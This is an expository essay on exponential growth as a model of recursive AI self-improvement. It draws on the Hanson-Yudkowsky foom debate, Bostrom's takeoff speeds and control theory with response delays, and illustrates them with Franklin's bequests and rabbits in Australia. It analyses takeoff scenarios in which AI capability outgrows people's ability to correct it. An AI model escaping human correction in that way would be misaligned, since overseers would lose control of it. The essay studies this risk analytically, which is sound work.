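# Exponential growth as a model of intelligence growth: how the growth constant separates fast from manageable

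## The growth equation and the test of what is manageable

A quantity grows exponentially when its rate of growth is proportional to its size. A savings account, for example, grows faster as its balance rises because it earns interest on past interest. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect AI to grow in the same way. A system that can do AI research could help build a better system, which could then do better research. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, and much of the worry about advanced AI concerns how fast it would run.

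"Foom" is slang for the most alarming possibility, a sudden leap from modest to overwhelming ability. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their long argument over whether to expect one. Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the book. Yudkowsky held that a process that improves its own ability to improve should either peter out quickly or go foom.

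*Why AI may not foom*, a 2013 reply on the internet forum LessWrong, points out that the only equation in Yudkowsky's passage is an ordinary exponential, and that whether such growth is frightening depends on "the multiplier in the exponent". It adds that money in the bank and rabbits also grow exponentially, at a pace that people can follow and keep in check, though Australian farmers have struggled to control rabbits. The point about the multiplier is mathematical and holds for anything that grows exponentially.

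### The exponential equation

An account that starts with £100 and pays 5% interest once a year holds £105 after a year. If the bank pays 2.5% every six months instead, the second payment includes interest on the first, and the account holds £105.06. Monthly payments give £105.12. More frequent payments add less and less, and the total never passes £105.13. That limit is 100 × e^0.05, where e is a constant, about 2.718, that appears whenever growth compounds continuously.

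The general form replaces the account with any quantity A:

dA/dt = kA

The left side is the speed at which A is changing at this instant. The equation makes that speed a fixed fraction k of whatever A happens to be. If A starts at A₀, then after a time t it has reached

A = A₀ · e^(kt)

Here k is the growth constant, the multiplier in the exponent. For the account it is 0.05 per year.

The doubling time, D, is a more intuitive measure. It satisfies e^(kD) = 2, so D = ln 2 / k, or about 0.69 / k. (The natural logarithm of a number, ln, is the power to which e must be raised to get that number.) The doubling time is 13.9 years at 5% a year and 13.9 days at 5% a day. The two curves differ only in the units on the time axis, so the shape of an exponential doesn't show whether people can keep up with it.

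To apply the equation to AI instead of bank accounts, *Why AI may not foom* assumes the philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If this thesis holds, the equation applies with A as the system's intelligence. The essay then splits the growth constant into two factors, the hardware available to the system and the ease of finding further improvements. One set of guesses gives a doubling time of 58 years.

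The growth constant k stays fixed only if improvements get harder at a particular rate. The essay models improvements as tiers, each of which doubles the quality of the software. A system that has just doubled works twice as fast, so the doubling time stays the same only if the next tier is twice as hard as the last. If difficulty more than doubles from tier to tier, growth is slower than exponential, and if it less than doubles, growth is faster. There is no particular reason to expect a factor of exactly two, so the exponential is a first approximation, good over stretches where the factor stays near two.

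A growth constant for AI is also meaningful only if we specify what is growing. Money and rabbits can be counted, but a commenter under the essay objected that no one can say that one human is twice as smart as another. In an online reading group, in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, a participant asked whether a more powerful computer is twice as smart because it calculates twice as many square roots in the same time, or smarter by a fixed amount because it can predict the weather a few days further ahead. If hardware power doubles steadily, the first measure gives exponential growth and the second gives linear growth.

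### Gain per cycle and cycle time

Most things that grow exponentially grow in cycles. Rabbits have litters, infections pass from person to person, and an AI developer uses one model to help train the next. Two numbers describe this growth. The gain per cycle, m, is the factor by which the quantity multiplies in one cycle, and the cycle time, T, is how long one cycle takes. Reactor physicists write the gain as k, and epidemiologists write it as R.

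The growth constant follows from these. Over one cycle the quantity multiplies by m, and by the exponential formula it also multiplies by e^(kT). So e^(kT) = m, and

k = ln(m) / T

*Superintelligence 6*, a guide to one chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives an example of a weak self-improving loop. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Google's own staff spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day searching, or 0.5% of their working hours, so the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time. The next improvement then comes 1.0005 times faster, which is the loop's gain. If each round took a year and brought the same gain, Google's productivity would take about 1,400 years to double this way.

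| Gain per cycle (m) | Cycle time (T) | Growth constant (k) | Doubling time (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0005 | 1 year | 0.0005 per year | about 1,400 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 0.69 per year | 1 year |
| 10 | 1 year | 2.3 per year | 110 days |
| 1.001 | 1 minute | 0.001 per minute | 11.6 hours |

A loop that grows by 0.1% every minute grows much faster than one that grows tenfold every year, because the doubling time is proportional to the cycle time T but inversely proportional to the logarithm of the gain per cycle m. Making the cycle five times shorter cuts the doubling time by a factor of 5, while raising the gain fivefold, from 2 to 10, cuts it by a factor of only 3.3.

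The exception is a gain close to 1, where small changes have large effects. Going from 1.001 to 1.002 halves the doubling time, and going from 1.001 to 0.999 turns growth into decay, because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. A small reduction may therefore be enough to stop a loop running just above 1, but a small error can also start a loop that was meant to stay below it.

### Response delay

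Growth is manageable if people can notice, understand and correct it before the quantity grows beyond their means of correction. They need time to collect figures, interpret them, decide what to do and act, and the action then takes time to work. The response delay, τ, is the whole interval from a change in the quantity to the moment a correction takes effect. During this delay the quantity multiplies by e^(kτ), or equivalently 2^(τ/D), where k is the growth constant and D is the doubling time.

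Take a delay of thirteen weeks, roughly what one would expect of a board that meets every quarter and acts at once:

| Doubling time | kτ | Growth during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 0.012 | 1.2% |
| 1 year | 0.17 | 19% |
| 4 months | 0.52 | 68% |
| 1 month | 2.1 | 8-fold |
| 1 week | 9.0 | 8,192-fold |

The same board is ample for the top row, becomes inadequate somewhere further down, and is useless for the bottom row. At least for the simplest kind of correction, we can find where it becomes inadequate using control theory, the branch of engineering that studies steering by feedback.

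Suppose people want to hold a quantity at some level, and let y be the amount by which it is off. Left alone, the error grows at the rate ky. People push back in proportion to the latest figure they have, which is τ old:

dy/dt = k·y(t) − g·y(t − τ)

The number g is the strength of the correction. With no delay, any g larger than k brings the error down to zero. With a delay this stops being true, and Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, prove that once τ reaches 1/k, no value of g works at all. The condition for control is

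kτ < 1

or, in doubling times, a delay shorter than about 1.44 D. In the table, the board can steer the first three quantities and cannot steer the last two.

A rough argument shows where the limit comes from. If the error changes slowly, the old figure is about y − τ·dy/dt, that is, today's error minus what it has gained since. Putting this into the equation and rearranging gives

(1 − gτ) · dy/dt = −(g − k) · y

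For the error to shrink, g has to be larger than k, and gτ has to be smaller than 1. Growth thus sets a floor under the strength of the correction and delay sets a ceiling over it. Anyone who has used a hotel shower with a long pipe knows the ceiling: turn the tap hard in answer to water that left the boiler a while ago, and the result is scalding, then freezing. With a shower the remedy is to turn the tap gently. With a growing quantity gentleness has a limit too, since a correction weaker than the growth never catches it. When kτ reaches 1 the floor meets the ceiling and no workable strength remains. (The approximation puts the ceiling at 1/τ. The exact one lies between 1/τ and 1.57/τ, but it meets the floor at the same point.)

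A correction can work with a delay close to 1.44 doubling times only if it is barely stronger than the growth, and then it takes a very long time to work. By Kunisch and Rodrigues's formula, the delay must be under 0.87 doubling times for a correction twice as strong as the growth, and under 0.40 for one five times as strong. A sensible working rule is therefore to respond in well under one doubling time.

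Hwang and Hwang reached the same limit for industrial processes by a different method in *On Stabilization of First-Order Plus Dead-Time Unstable Processes Using PID Controllers*. They credited it to several earlier authors, so the result is older than Kunisch and Rodrigues suppose.

The rule kτ = 1 applies to corrections that subtract from the quantity in proportion to its last known size. Governments and companies can sometimes act on k itself instead, by lowering the gain per cycle or lengthening the cycle. If they can push the gain below 1 and keep it there, the quantity shrinks without fine steering, and a delay of several doubling times may be survivable, though the quantity will have grown by a factor of 2^(τ/D) before they act. For institutions, then, kτ = 1 is better treated as a warning mark than as a law. Ordinary corrections in response to ordinary reports can work while kτ is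 below 1, but above that people have to anticipate the growth or stop the loop outright.

### What prediction changes

A responder can react more slowly if they know how fast a figure was changing as well as its value. Hwang and Hwang found that using the rate of change raises the limit on kτ from 1 to 1 plus the weight the controller puts on that rate. The weight must stay below 1, so the limit can approach 2 but not reach it, and the tolerable delay stays under 2.9 doubling times. Reacting to accumulated past errors lowers the limit.

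Full prediction goes further by computing what the state will be when the correction arrives. Kunisch and Rodrigues start from the present estimate, let it grow for a time τ, and include the effect of every correction already on its way. They then size the new correction for that future state. If the forecast is right, the delay no longer causes instability, however long it is.

The forecast has to be right, though, because exponential growth also magnifies errors. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) calculates this effect for a person balancing a stick on an open hand. A tilting stick at first falls away from upright exponentially, at a rate k, and the brain sees it and moves the hand after a delay τ of about 0.3 seconds. In the paper's model, any controller amplifies measurement errors in the worst case by a factor of at least e^(kτ), which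 is again 2^(τ/D).

Their formula gives a factor of at least 2.6 for a stick with an effective length of one metre, whose tilt doubles every 0.22 seconds. For a stick a quarter as long, the tilt doubles in half the time and the factor is at least 6.5. Shorter sticks are harder to balance. Stein (2003), a control engineer who used the same demonstration in a lecture, could balance a long stick in front of an audience but not a very short one. Balancing is also harder when a person looks too low on the stick, because the lower part moves less and gives less information about the fall.

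An error in the growth constant does similar damage. Suppose a response takes a year and planners believe the doubling time is two months, so they prepare for six doublings, a factor of 64. If the true doubling time is six weeks, they face between eight and nine doublings, a factor of about 400. If the doubling time were ten years, the same percentage error would hardly change the growth expected over a one-year delay. Growth is therefore easier to predict when it is slow, which is also when the responder least needs an accurate prediction.

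### Corrective power

A timely correction can still be too small. Growth adds kA per unit of time, and if people can remove at most C in the same time, they can bring the quantity down only while

kA < C

Above the level C/k, growth exceeds the largest correction available. In Stein's words, systems with unstable parts are "only locally stable" under control, meaning that the controller brings them back after a small disturbance but never after one that is too large.

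Suppose a pest doubles every week and people can remove 1,000 animals a week. The growth constant is 0.69 per week, so removal can't keep up once the population passes about 1,440. At 1,000 animals, the pest adds about 690 a week, and people can still shrink the population. If they wait a week, there are 2,000 animals adding nearly 1,400 a week, and removing 1,000 a week is no longer enough.

For a population that starts at A₀, the time left before that point is D × log₂(C / kA₀), where the logarithm is the number of doublings. Doubling the capacity to remove animals adds only one doubling time. Multiplying it by ten adds 3.3 doubling times, which is 46 years for a quantity that grows at 5% a year and 23 days for one that doubles every week. When D is short, extra capacity is a poor substitute for acting quickly. The formula overestimates the time left if the growing population reduces C,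 for instance by wearing out the people who fight it.

Bostrom used a similar standard to classify the possible growth of AI. He distinguished three speeds of "takeoff", the transition from a machine with roughly human intelligence to one far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He linked each speed to the kinds of response that would be feasible.

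His spans measure the whole transition, not one doubling, and no one knows how many doublings it would contain. Suppose, for illustration, that it contains ten. If the transition took ten years, intelligence would double every year, and the delay rule would allow responses to lag by up to 17 months, which is enough time for some legislation. If it took one year, the maximum lag would be seven and a half weeks. If it took a day, the maximum would be three and a half hours, and whatever people had not prepared beforehand would probably come too late.

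Bostrom's growth equation sets the rate of change in intelligence equal to "optimization power", the effort going into improvement, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making the system smarter. If the system supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, the equation is again dA/dt = kA, with k as the inverse of recalcitrance. Bostrom expected effort to rise and recalcitrance probably to fall, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. *Superintelligence 6* lays out the argument in ten steps and finds it unconvincing. It identifies the weakest step as the claim that a project near human level would soon supply most of its own improvement. Until it does, its growth depends mainly on the people working on it, and the feedback is more like that of Google's search engine than foom.

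The equation cannot settle that dispute because it takes k as given. Past cases can at least show what k was and whether people kept up. The questions for each case are how large the growth constant was, whether the gain per cycle or the cycle time set it, how long people took to respond, and whether their correction or something else eventually slowed the growth.

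## Compound interest: Franklin's bequests to Boston and Philadelphia

When Benjamin Franklin died in April 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston, where he was born, and Philadelphia, where he made his career, to grow at compound interest for two hundred years. According to DeLeon (1993), the idea came from the French mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour, who had parodied Franklin's *Poor Richard* with a character who left a small sum to collect interest for 500 years. Franklin wrote back to thank him.

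*The Franklin Trust* (Vierling, 1923) reprints Franklin's instructions. Each city was to lend the money at 5% a year to married craftsmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship. Borrowers would repay a tenth of the loan each year plus interest, and the managers would lend these payments out again. Franklin expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a century. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the other £31,000 for another hundred years, which he expected to turn it into £4,061,000.

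Franklin's arithmetic was sound. At 5%, £1,000 grows to £131,501 in a century. Vierling suggests that Franklin's slightly lower figure came from a four-place table of logarithms. Interest of 5% compounded annually corresponds to a growth constant of ln 1.05, or 0.0488 per year, and a doubling time of 14.2 years.

### What the two funds earned

The best figures for Boston come from *The Franklin Foundation vs. Attorney General & others* (1960), a Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court case over whether to end the trust early. Boston received the £1,000, worth $4,444.44, in March 1791. In January 1894 the fund held $431,395.70, and the managers paid $329,300.38 of it to the city.

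Philadelphia's fund did much worse than Boston's. *Ben Franklin's Gift that Keeps on Giving* (Schwartz, 2009) puts it at roughly $100,000 in 1890, while *Ben Franklin Trusts* (Carosa, 2017) gives $114,000 after one hundred years. By 1907 it held $172,350, of which $133,076 went to the Franklin Institute, a science museum, according to *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*. *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble* (Butterfield, 1990) reported in April 1990 that Boston had $4.5 million and Philadelphia had $2 million. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) compares the combined $6.5 million with Franklin's forecast of $36 million.

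Comparing only the first and last balances would give Boston a growth constant of 0.035 per year. That is too low, because it treats the money paid out in 1894 as if the fund had never earned it. The calculation has to stop at each payout and start again from what was left:

| Fund and period | Start | End | Growth | k per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin's plan, each century | | | 131-fold | 0.0488 | 14.2 years |
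| Boston, 1791–1894 | $4,444 | $431,396 | 97-fold | 0.0446 | 15.5 years |
| Boston, 1894–1990 | $102,095 | $4.5 million | 44-fold | 0.0393 | 17.6 years |
| Philadelphia, 1791–1907 | $4,444 | $172,350 | 39-fold | 0.0315 | 22.0 years |
| Philadelphia, 1907–1990 | $39,274 | $2.0 million | 51-fold | 0.0474 | 14.6 years |

These constants describe growth in dollars, not adjusted for inflation. In the first period, Boston's was higher than Philadelphia's by 0.013 per year, a little over one percentage point of interest. If two funds start equal and their growth constants differ by Δk, the faster-growing fund is e^(Δk·t) times as large as the other after t years. With a difference of 0.013, it is 14% larger after ten years, 3.7 times as large after a hundred and almost 14 times as large after two hundred.

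The growth constant has just as large an effect over the whole plan. Without any payouts, and with the growth rates in the table, Boston would have ended with about $19 million and Philadelphia with about $9 million. At Franklin's 5%, each fund would have reached $76 million. Boston's average growth constant over the two centuries was 0.042, only 14% below Franklin's, but the city would have ended with a quarter of the money.

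### Why Boston pulled ahead

Philadelphia did set up its fund, although Vierling had heard that the city spent the legacy at once. An 1837 report to the city's council, reprinted in *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times*, shows that the fund had lent to 193 people, 112 of whom still had loans outstanding. Nineteen had repaid neither principal nor interest, although some of their accounts had been open for 34 years. Fifty-eight bonds, which may include some from those nineteen borrowers, were possibly too old to enforce.

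The council's committee valued the fund at $23,627 if every borrower paid, but it considered full repayment hopeless. It considered a safer estimate to be $16,192, the receipts of the past ten years. Full compounding would have produced nearly $40,000, and the committee remarked that simple interest would have produced about as much as the city had. A $260 loan left unpaid for 34 years cost the fund about $1,370, the amount it would have grown to at 5% compound interest.

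Boston had trouble with its borrowers too. Its treasurer, William Minot, wrote in 1836 that the guarantors had to repay all or part of at least 50 of the last 91 loans. No one had taken great care to accumulate the fund until about twenty years earlier. Since then, the managers had put spare money into the Massachusetts Hospital Life Insurance Company, where it earned about 5⅓% a year.

Minot's figures add up to about $24,300, so Boston's growth constant had been only 0.037 until then. From 1836 to July 1891, when the fund passed $391,000 according to *Additional Info on Problems in Boston and Philadelphia*, it was 0.051, slightly higher than Franklin had assumed. By 1836 the managers were lending less than 6% of the money to craftsmen, and they made their last such loan in 1886. Boston came close to Franklin's financial target largely because the managers gave up the loans he had expected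 to produce the growth.

Demand for the loans was disappearing anyway, because factories were replacing workshops and fewer young men served apprenticeships or set up on their own. In 1873 Philadelphia's trustees complained that borrowers made little use of the fund because its $300 limit was too low, and asked permission to lend $600. Schwartz adds that officials diverted large sums from the bequests to cover public debt in Philadelphia and to pay for construction in Boston.

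Boston's fund finished with more money than Philadelphia's because it had entered the second period with far more. The historian Whitfield Bell, whom Butterfield interviewed, attributed the difference between the final balances to wiser investment in Boston, which fits the first century but not the second. Philadelphia's fund grew faster than Boston's after the first payout. Boston had five times as much money as Philadelphia in 1951, according to Carosa, but only a little over twice as much in 1990. Philadelphia lent mostly for home mortgages in the last fifty years, according to DeLeon, while a ruling let Boston lend to medical and science students at 2% until they graduated. The difference in interest may partly explain why the gap narrowed.

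The growth was slow enough for even very slow institutions to manage. Franklin's descendants sued for the money in 1890 and lost their last appeal in May 1893. The suit delayed Boston's first payout, but the fund grew by just 10% between July 1891 and January 1894. The payout then removed about two doublings, or 32 years of growth. A further dispute over who had the right to manage the fund lasted until 1904, but the money remained under control.

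### The share that is reinvested

Franklin's plan depended on lending out the interest as well as the original sum. Yudkowsky used the same point to explain self-improving AI in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), which imagines a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend then buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 in interest a year. Because he spends the interest too, his total earnings still grow in a straight line, by $100,500 a year instead of $100,000.

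The friend then offers to buy a $100 bond every year, but that doesn't make his growth exponential either. Yudkowsky's test is whether an unexpected $10,000 would make his later earnings grow faster. If he keeps buying $100 of bonds a year regardless, the windfall makes no long-term difference. If he always invests half of any money he finds, the windfall raises his income, which raises his investments, which raise his income again.

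Finally, the friend puts $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the coupons. His holdings y then follow

dy/dt = 0.8 × 0.05 × y

and after t years he has $100,000 × e^(0.04t). The growth constant is the interest rate times the share reinvested. At 80% the money doubles every 17 years instead of every 14. With a share of 0.1%, which the friend also suggests, the doubling time would be about 14,000 years. The curve would still be exponential, but no one would live to see it bend.

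In the first period, Boston's fund grew as if it had earned Franklin's 5% and reinvested 91% of the interest, and Philadelphia's grew as if it had reinvested 65%. These percentages combine the effects of bad debts, idle balances and changes in the interest rate.

Yudkowsky applied the parable to software and research tools. A compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, can speed itself up by optimising its own code, but only once, like someone who buys a single bond. Two better-known examples were Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules of thumb, and the work of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and built computer tools to help people, including his own team, work better. Yudkowsky thought both men had used their scientific ability to buy "bonds" that "paid a relatively low coupon" in further scientific ability.

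Robin Hanson had asked in the comments how Engelbart could be "not recursive enough" if a process was either recursive or not. The answer about coupons makes recursion a matter of degree, so a claim that AI will improve itself needs an estimate of the coupon.

Such estimates are hard to make from outside the industry. Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would hardly change the pace of chip development, perhaps shortening the doubling time from eighteen months to seventeen. A commenter who had worked at Intel disagreed, saying that chip design relied heavily on simulation and that more computing power sped up progress, probably almost in proportion.

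### Judging exponential growth by eye

Franklin calculated his totals, but people who estimate such totals by intuition usually guess far too low, an error known as exponential growth bias. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed participants a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be five years later. The index nearly triples every year, so the answer is about 22,000. In tasks like this, two-thirds of the participants often gave less than a tenth of the correct value. They also underestimated growth shown in graphs, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience of growing processes improved their answers.

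The error was larger when growth was faster, but slow growth also misleads people if they look far enough ahead. A straight-line forecast multiplies a quantity by 1 + kt, while exponential growth multiplies it by e^(kt). At 5% a year, the difference is negligible after one year, but after twenty the forecast is 26% too low. After a century, it would put Franklin's £1,000 at £6,000 instead of £131,000. Under the delay rule, kτ < 1, a response to 5% growth can lag by up to twenty years, and a straight-line forecast over that period is not badly wrong.

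Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used an American survey that asked people how much they would repay in total on $1,000 of furniture bought in twelve monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. A person who expects to repay $1,200 may well say 20%, but the true rate is about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Nearly everyone underestimated the rate. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after controlling for many other differences, but this correlation can't prove that exponential growth bias was the cause.

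Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, also found the bias when they paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers. They estimated that about a third of people ignored compounding altogether. A simple graphical aid did not reduce the bias.

Other kinds of help have worked better. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans tended to see the growth of COVID-19 in their country as linear. Instructions to avoid this mistake raised their estimates and their support for social distancing (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). In a field experiment in rural China, Song found that explaining compound interest raised pension contributions by roughly 40% (*Financial Illiteracy and Pension Contributions*, 2020). Both results show that an explanation can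 change what people decide, though neither shows that people learned to extrapolate accurately.

How growth is described also affects how well people judge it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) described the same epidemic to some participants by its daily growth rate and to others by its doubling time. Most participants greatly underestimated how many infections a slower spread would prevent, but doubling times reduced the error. One likely reason is that doublings are easy to count. At Franklin's 5%, money doubles about seven times in a century, which multiplies it by 128, close to his figure of 131.

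## Rabbits in Australia

Rabbits multiply much faster than Franklin's money did. *Why AI may not foom* says that people can follow such growth and keep it in check, and Australia is the obvious test of that claim. On Christmas Day 1859, a ship reached Melbourne with 24 rabbits for Thomas Austin, a settler who wanted something to hunt on Barwon Park, his estate near Geelong in Victoria. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) quotes a report that the "Austin rabbits" numbered in the thousands within three years. In 1865 Austin told a newspaper that he had killed 20,000 of them, as proof of how well English rabbits bred.

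Five domestic rabbits came to Australia with the first British settlers in 1788, and people brought in more on over 90 other occasions before 1859. Nearly all of these populations died out or did not spread. Alves and colleagues sequenced genes from 187 rabbits and found that 57 of the 62 from mainland Australia belonged to a single genetic group. Its closest British relatives live in south-west England, where Austin's family had caught his rabbits.

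According to the study, Austin's rabbits spread where earlier imports had not because his included wild animals, while the earlier ones were mostly domestic. New pastures and the killing of predators also helped, but if they had been the only causes, several local populations should have spread instead of one. The growth constant therefore depended on the kind of rabbit as well as the environment, and after seventy years of harmless rabbits, the colonists had little reason to expect an invasion.

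### The growth constant and the removal fraction

In NSW DPI's *Rabbit biology and distribution*, a guide from the New South Wales agriculture department, the 24 rabbits grow to over 20,000 within six years. That gives

k = ln(20,000 / 24) / 6 = 1.12 per year

and a doubling time of 7.4 months. The final count is uncertain, but the logarithm makes this matter less than one might think. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Background document to the Threat abatement plan for competition and land degradation* (2016) has 14,000 instead of 20,000, which only lengthens the doubling time to 7.8 months. Both figures seem to come from hunting tallies, which leave out the rabbits that survived or moved away, so the true growth was probably faster. If "thousands" after three years meant 2,000, the early doubling time was 5.6 months.

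Rabbits breed from an early age and have large litters. *Comparative Dynamics of Australasian Rabbit-Populations* (1987), which sampled rabbits shot at twelve sites, found that females reach the full adult pregnancy rate at about 27 weeks. An adult female produced between 15 and 53 young a year, depending on the site. Only an estimated 1–10% of young survive past their first year, according to *Managing Vertebrate Pests* (Williams, Parer and colleagues, 1995), a handbook published with the national science agency CSIRO.

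Small changes in that survival rate have a large effect on k. Suppose a female has 30 young a year, half of them daughters, and has an even chance of surviving the year herself. If 10% of her daughters survive, she leaves two females on average, counting herself, and the population doubles in a year. If 1% survive, she leaves 0.65 and the population shrinks by about a third. The population at Barwon Park tripled every year, which would require a survival rate of about 17%, or somewhat less if some daughters breed in their first year. Austin's hunters may have raised the survival rate by killing predators, including 448 hawks, 23 eagles and 622 native cats in 1866 alone.

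To hold a population steady, people have to cancel a year's growth every year. If the population would otherwise multiply by e^k, they can leave only a fraction e^(−k) of it, so the fraction they must remove is

1 − e^(−k)

| Case | k per year | Doubling time | Share to remove every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin's money at 5% | 0.049 | 14.2 years | 4.8% |
| Foxes, maximum growth | 1.05 | 7.9 months | 65% |
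| Barwon Park, 24 to 20,000 rabbits in six years | 1.12 | 7.4 months | 67% |
| Barwon Park, 24 to 2,000 rabbits in three years | 1.47 | 5.6 months | 77% |
| House mice, maximum growth | 3.5 | 2.4 months | 97% |

The shares for foxes and mice come from *On rate of increase (r)*, a study of how fast foxes, house mice and rabbits multiply in the wild in Australia. It estimated what share of each species people would have to kill or sterilise to stop it growing at its maximum rate. The share for rabbits fell between the other two, so the formula above puts their shortest doubling time between 2.4 and 7.9 months. The study concluded that the share required for rabbits could be higher than what control programmes actually removed.

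Rabbits seldom grow at that rate for long. The same study found that average growth from one year to the next was indistinguishable from zero, and Smith and Trout (1995), in *Using Leslie matrices to determine wild rabbit population growth*, calculated that English rabbits only slightly more than replace themselves in an average year. Rabbits multiply at the maximum rate when they have plenty of food and space, as at the edge of an invasion or after a successful poisoning campaign has left the survivors with little competition.

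### The spread across the continent

According to Williams and colleagues, the rabbits took about 15 years to reach the border of New South Wales and another 15 to enter Queensland. By 1900 they were in Western Australia and the Northern Territory. They advanced by 10–15 km a year through wet, forested country and by more than 100 km a year across dry grazing land. Alves and colleagues call the spread the fastest colonisation by an introduced mammal ever recorded. Shelter in the burrows of native animals and under timber felled by settlers helped the rabbits spread, as did people who sometimes took them along for meat or sport.

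The rabbit population can't have kept doubling every seven months. At that rate the original 24 would have become 200 million by early 1874, when rabbits had barely reached New South Wales. Australia has about 200 million rabbits today, according to KVIA, an American television station, in a 2022 report on the genetic study.

Rabbits behind the front were running out of food and space, so only those near the edge could keep multiplying at full speed. If the edge moves outwards at a steady pace, the occupied area grows with the square of time t, so its growth rate is 2/t. After 20 years the area is growing by 10% a year and takes a little over eight years to double. The real front sped up when it reached dry country, but the occupied area still grew more slowly than the rabbit population at its edge. A farmer at the edge had months to respond, while governments further away had years or decades.

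### The logistic curve

The simplest equation for growth that runs out of room adds one factor to the exponential:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/L)

Here A is the population and L is the carrying capacity, the largest population that the available food and space can support. (Ecologists usually write it as K, but L is easier to tell apart from k.) When A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The growth rate per rabbit falls by half at half the carrying capacity and reaches zero at L. The population therefore follows an S-shaped curve called the logistic. With k at 1.12 per year, a population takes about four years to grow from 1% of the carrying capacity to half of it, and another four to reach 99%.

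The early part of a logistic curve looks so much like an exponential that it gives little indication of where the ceiling is. In Australia, the ceiling on rabbit density was far above the level that damages the land. The Commonwealth of Australia cites research suggesting that fewer than 0.5 rabbits per hectare can stop most native trees and shrubs from regenerating. Williams and colleagues collected densities from 27 sites, which ranged from 2 to 97 rabbits per hectare even after disease had reduced the population. Even the lowest was four times the harmful level. A ceiling on AI capability would likewise be reassuring only if people could live with capability at that level.

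The number of rabbits the land can support also changes. In the dry interior, rabbits multiply over several good seasons and then fall to about 1% of their peak when drought kills the vegetation. People can also lower the limit by destroying the warrens that protect rabbits from heat and predators.

The logistic equation also explains how people can kill enormous numbers of rabbits every year without getting rid of them. If they remove rabbits at a steady rate h, measured in the same units as k, the population settles at

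A = L(1 − h/k)

Math Insight's *Harvest of natural populations* gives the example of a population with a carrying capacity of 1,000 and a maximum growth rate of 20% a year. Removing 10% a year leaves 500 animals indefinitely, and the population dies out only if the removal rate exceeds 20%. For rabbits with a growth constant of 1.12, killing half of them every year would leave the population stable at 38% of its carrying capacity.

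### From bounties to viruses

Colonial governments made landholders responsible for controlling rabbits on their own land. Landholders shot, trapped, poisoned and fenced, and some released cats. In their handbook, Williams and colleagues judge most of these methods relatively ineffective. Bounties and a market for meat and fur turned trapping into a profitable industry. In 1965–66 one cattle station, Innamincka, supplied six million rabbits to a meat chiller. But trappers go where rabbits are plentiful and have little reason to pursue the last few, so Williams and colleagues see no role for commercial hunting in rabbit control, however large the catch.

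Queensland began a rabbit-proof fence in 1893. Western Australia decided to build one in 1901 and finished it in 1907, but rabbits had entered the state by 1900. *The rabbit impact in Australia*, from the national pest-control information service PestSmart, describes a 1,700 km fence that failed to stop them. A fence doesn't reduce the growth constant or the number of rabbits already past it. Some farmers did better with fences around their own properties, because they could kill the rabbits inside without others replacing them, and a few eliminated rabbits from their land.

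The first method to work across the country was myxomatosis, a viral rabbit disease spread by mosquitoes and fleas. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, a review of the virus's evolution, dates the first proposal to use it to 1918. Scientists tested it in the 1930s, but their field releases failed because they had chosen very dry sites with no mosquitoes. They tried again in wetter areas, and in December 1950 the virus began to spread from the Murray Valley across south-eastern Australia. It initially killed over 99% of the rabbits it infected, according to the Commonwealth of Australia, and Williams and colleagues estimate that the rabbit population fell by about 95% in most of the south.

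Rabbits then evolved resistance, and the common strains of the virus became less deadly. Between 1960 and 1975, the disease killed about 40–60% of infected rabbits. At Barwon Park's growth rate, a population needs about four years to recover from losing 99% of its members, but only 7.4 months to recover from losing half. One outbreak a year would no longer cancel a year's growth at that rate, although drought, predators and poison still killed rabbits too. From 1968 the authorities introduced European rabbit fleas to carry the virus where mosquitoes were scarce, and rabbit numbers fell sharply again in several regions.

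Estimates of the recovery differ widely. Williams and colleagues put rabbit numbers in the early 1990s at about 5% of their former level in wetter areas and perhaps 25% in dry ones, but stress that no one really knows. The Commonwealth of Australia puts them at about half their former level just before the next virus arrived in 1995. There is no good figure for the peak population either. If today's 200 million rabbits are no more than half the peak, the peak was at least 400 million, but this estimate combines two rough numbers.

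The new virus was a calicivirus that causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease. The Invasive Species Council (2023), a conservation group, reports that it reduced rabbit populations by over 90%, but that numbers have been climbing again since 2002 as rabbits have become resistant. The virus still greatly reduced lost farm production. The Western Australian Department of Agriculture's *European rabbit* puts the losses at no less than $600 million a year in 1996 and about $206 million a year since the release.

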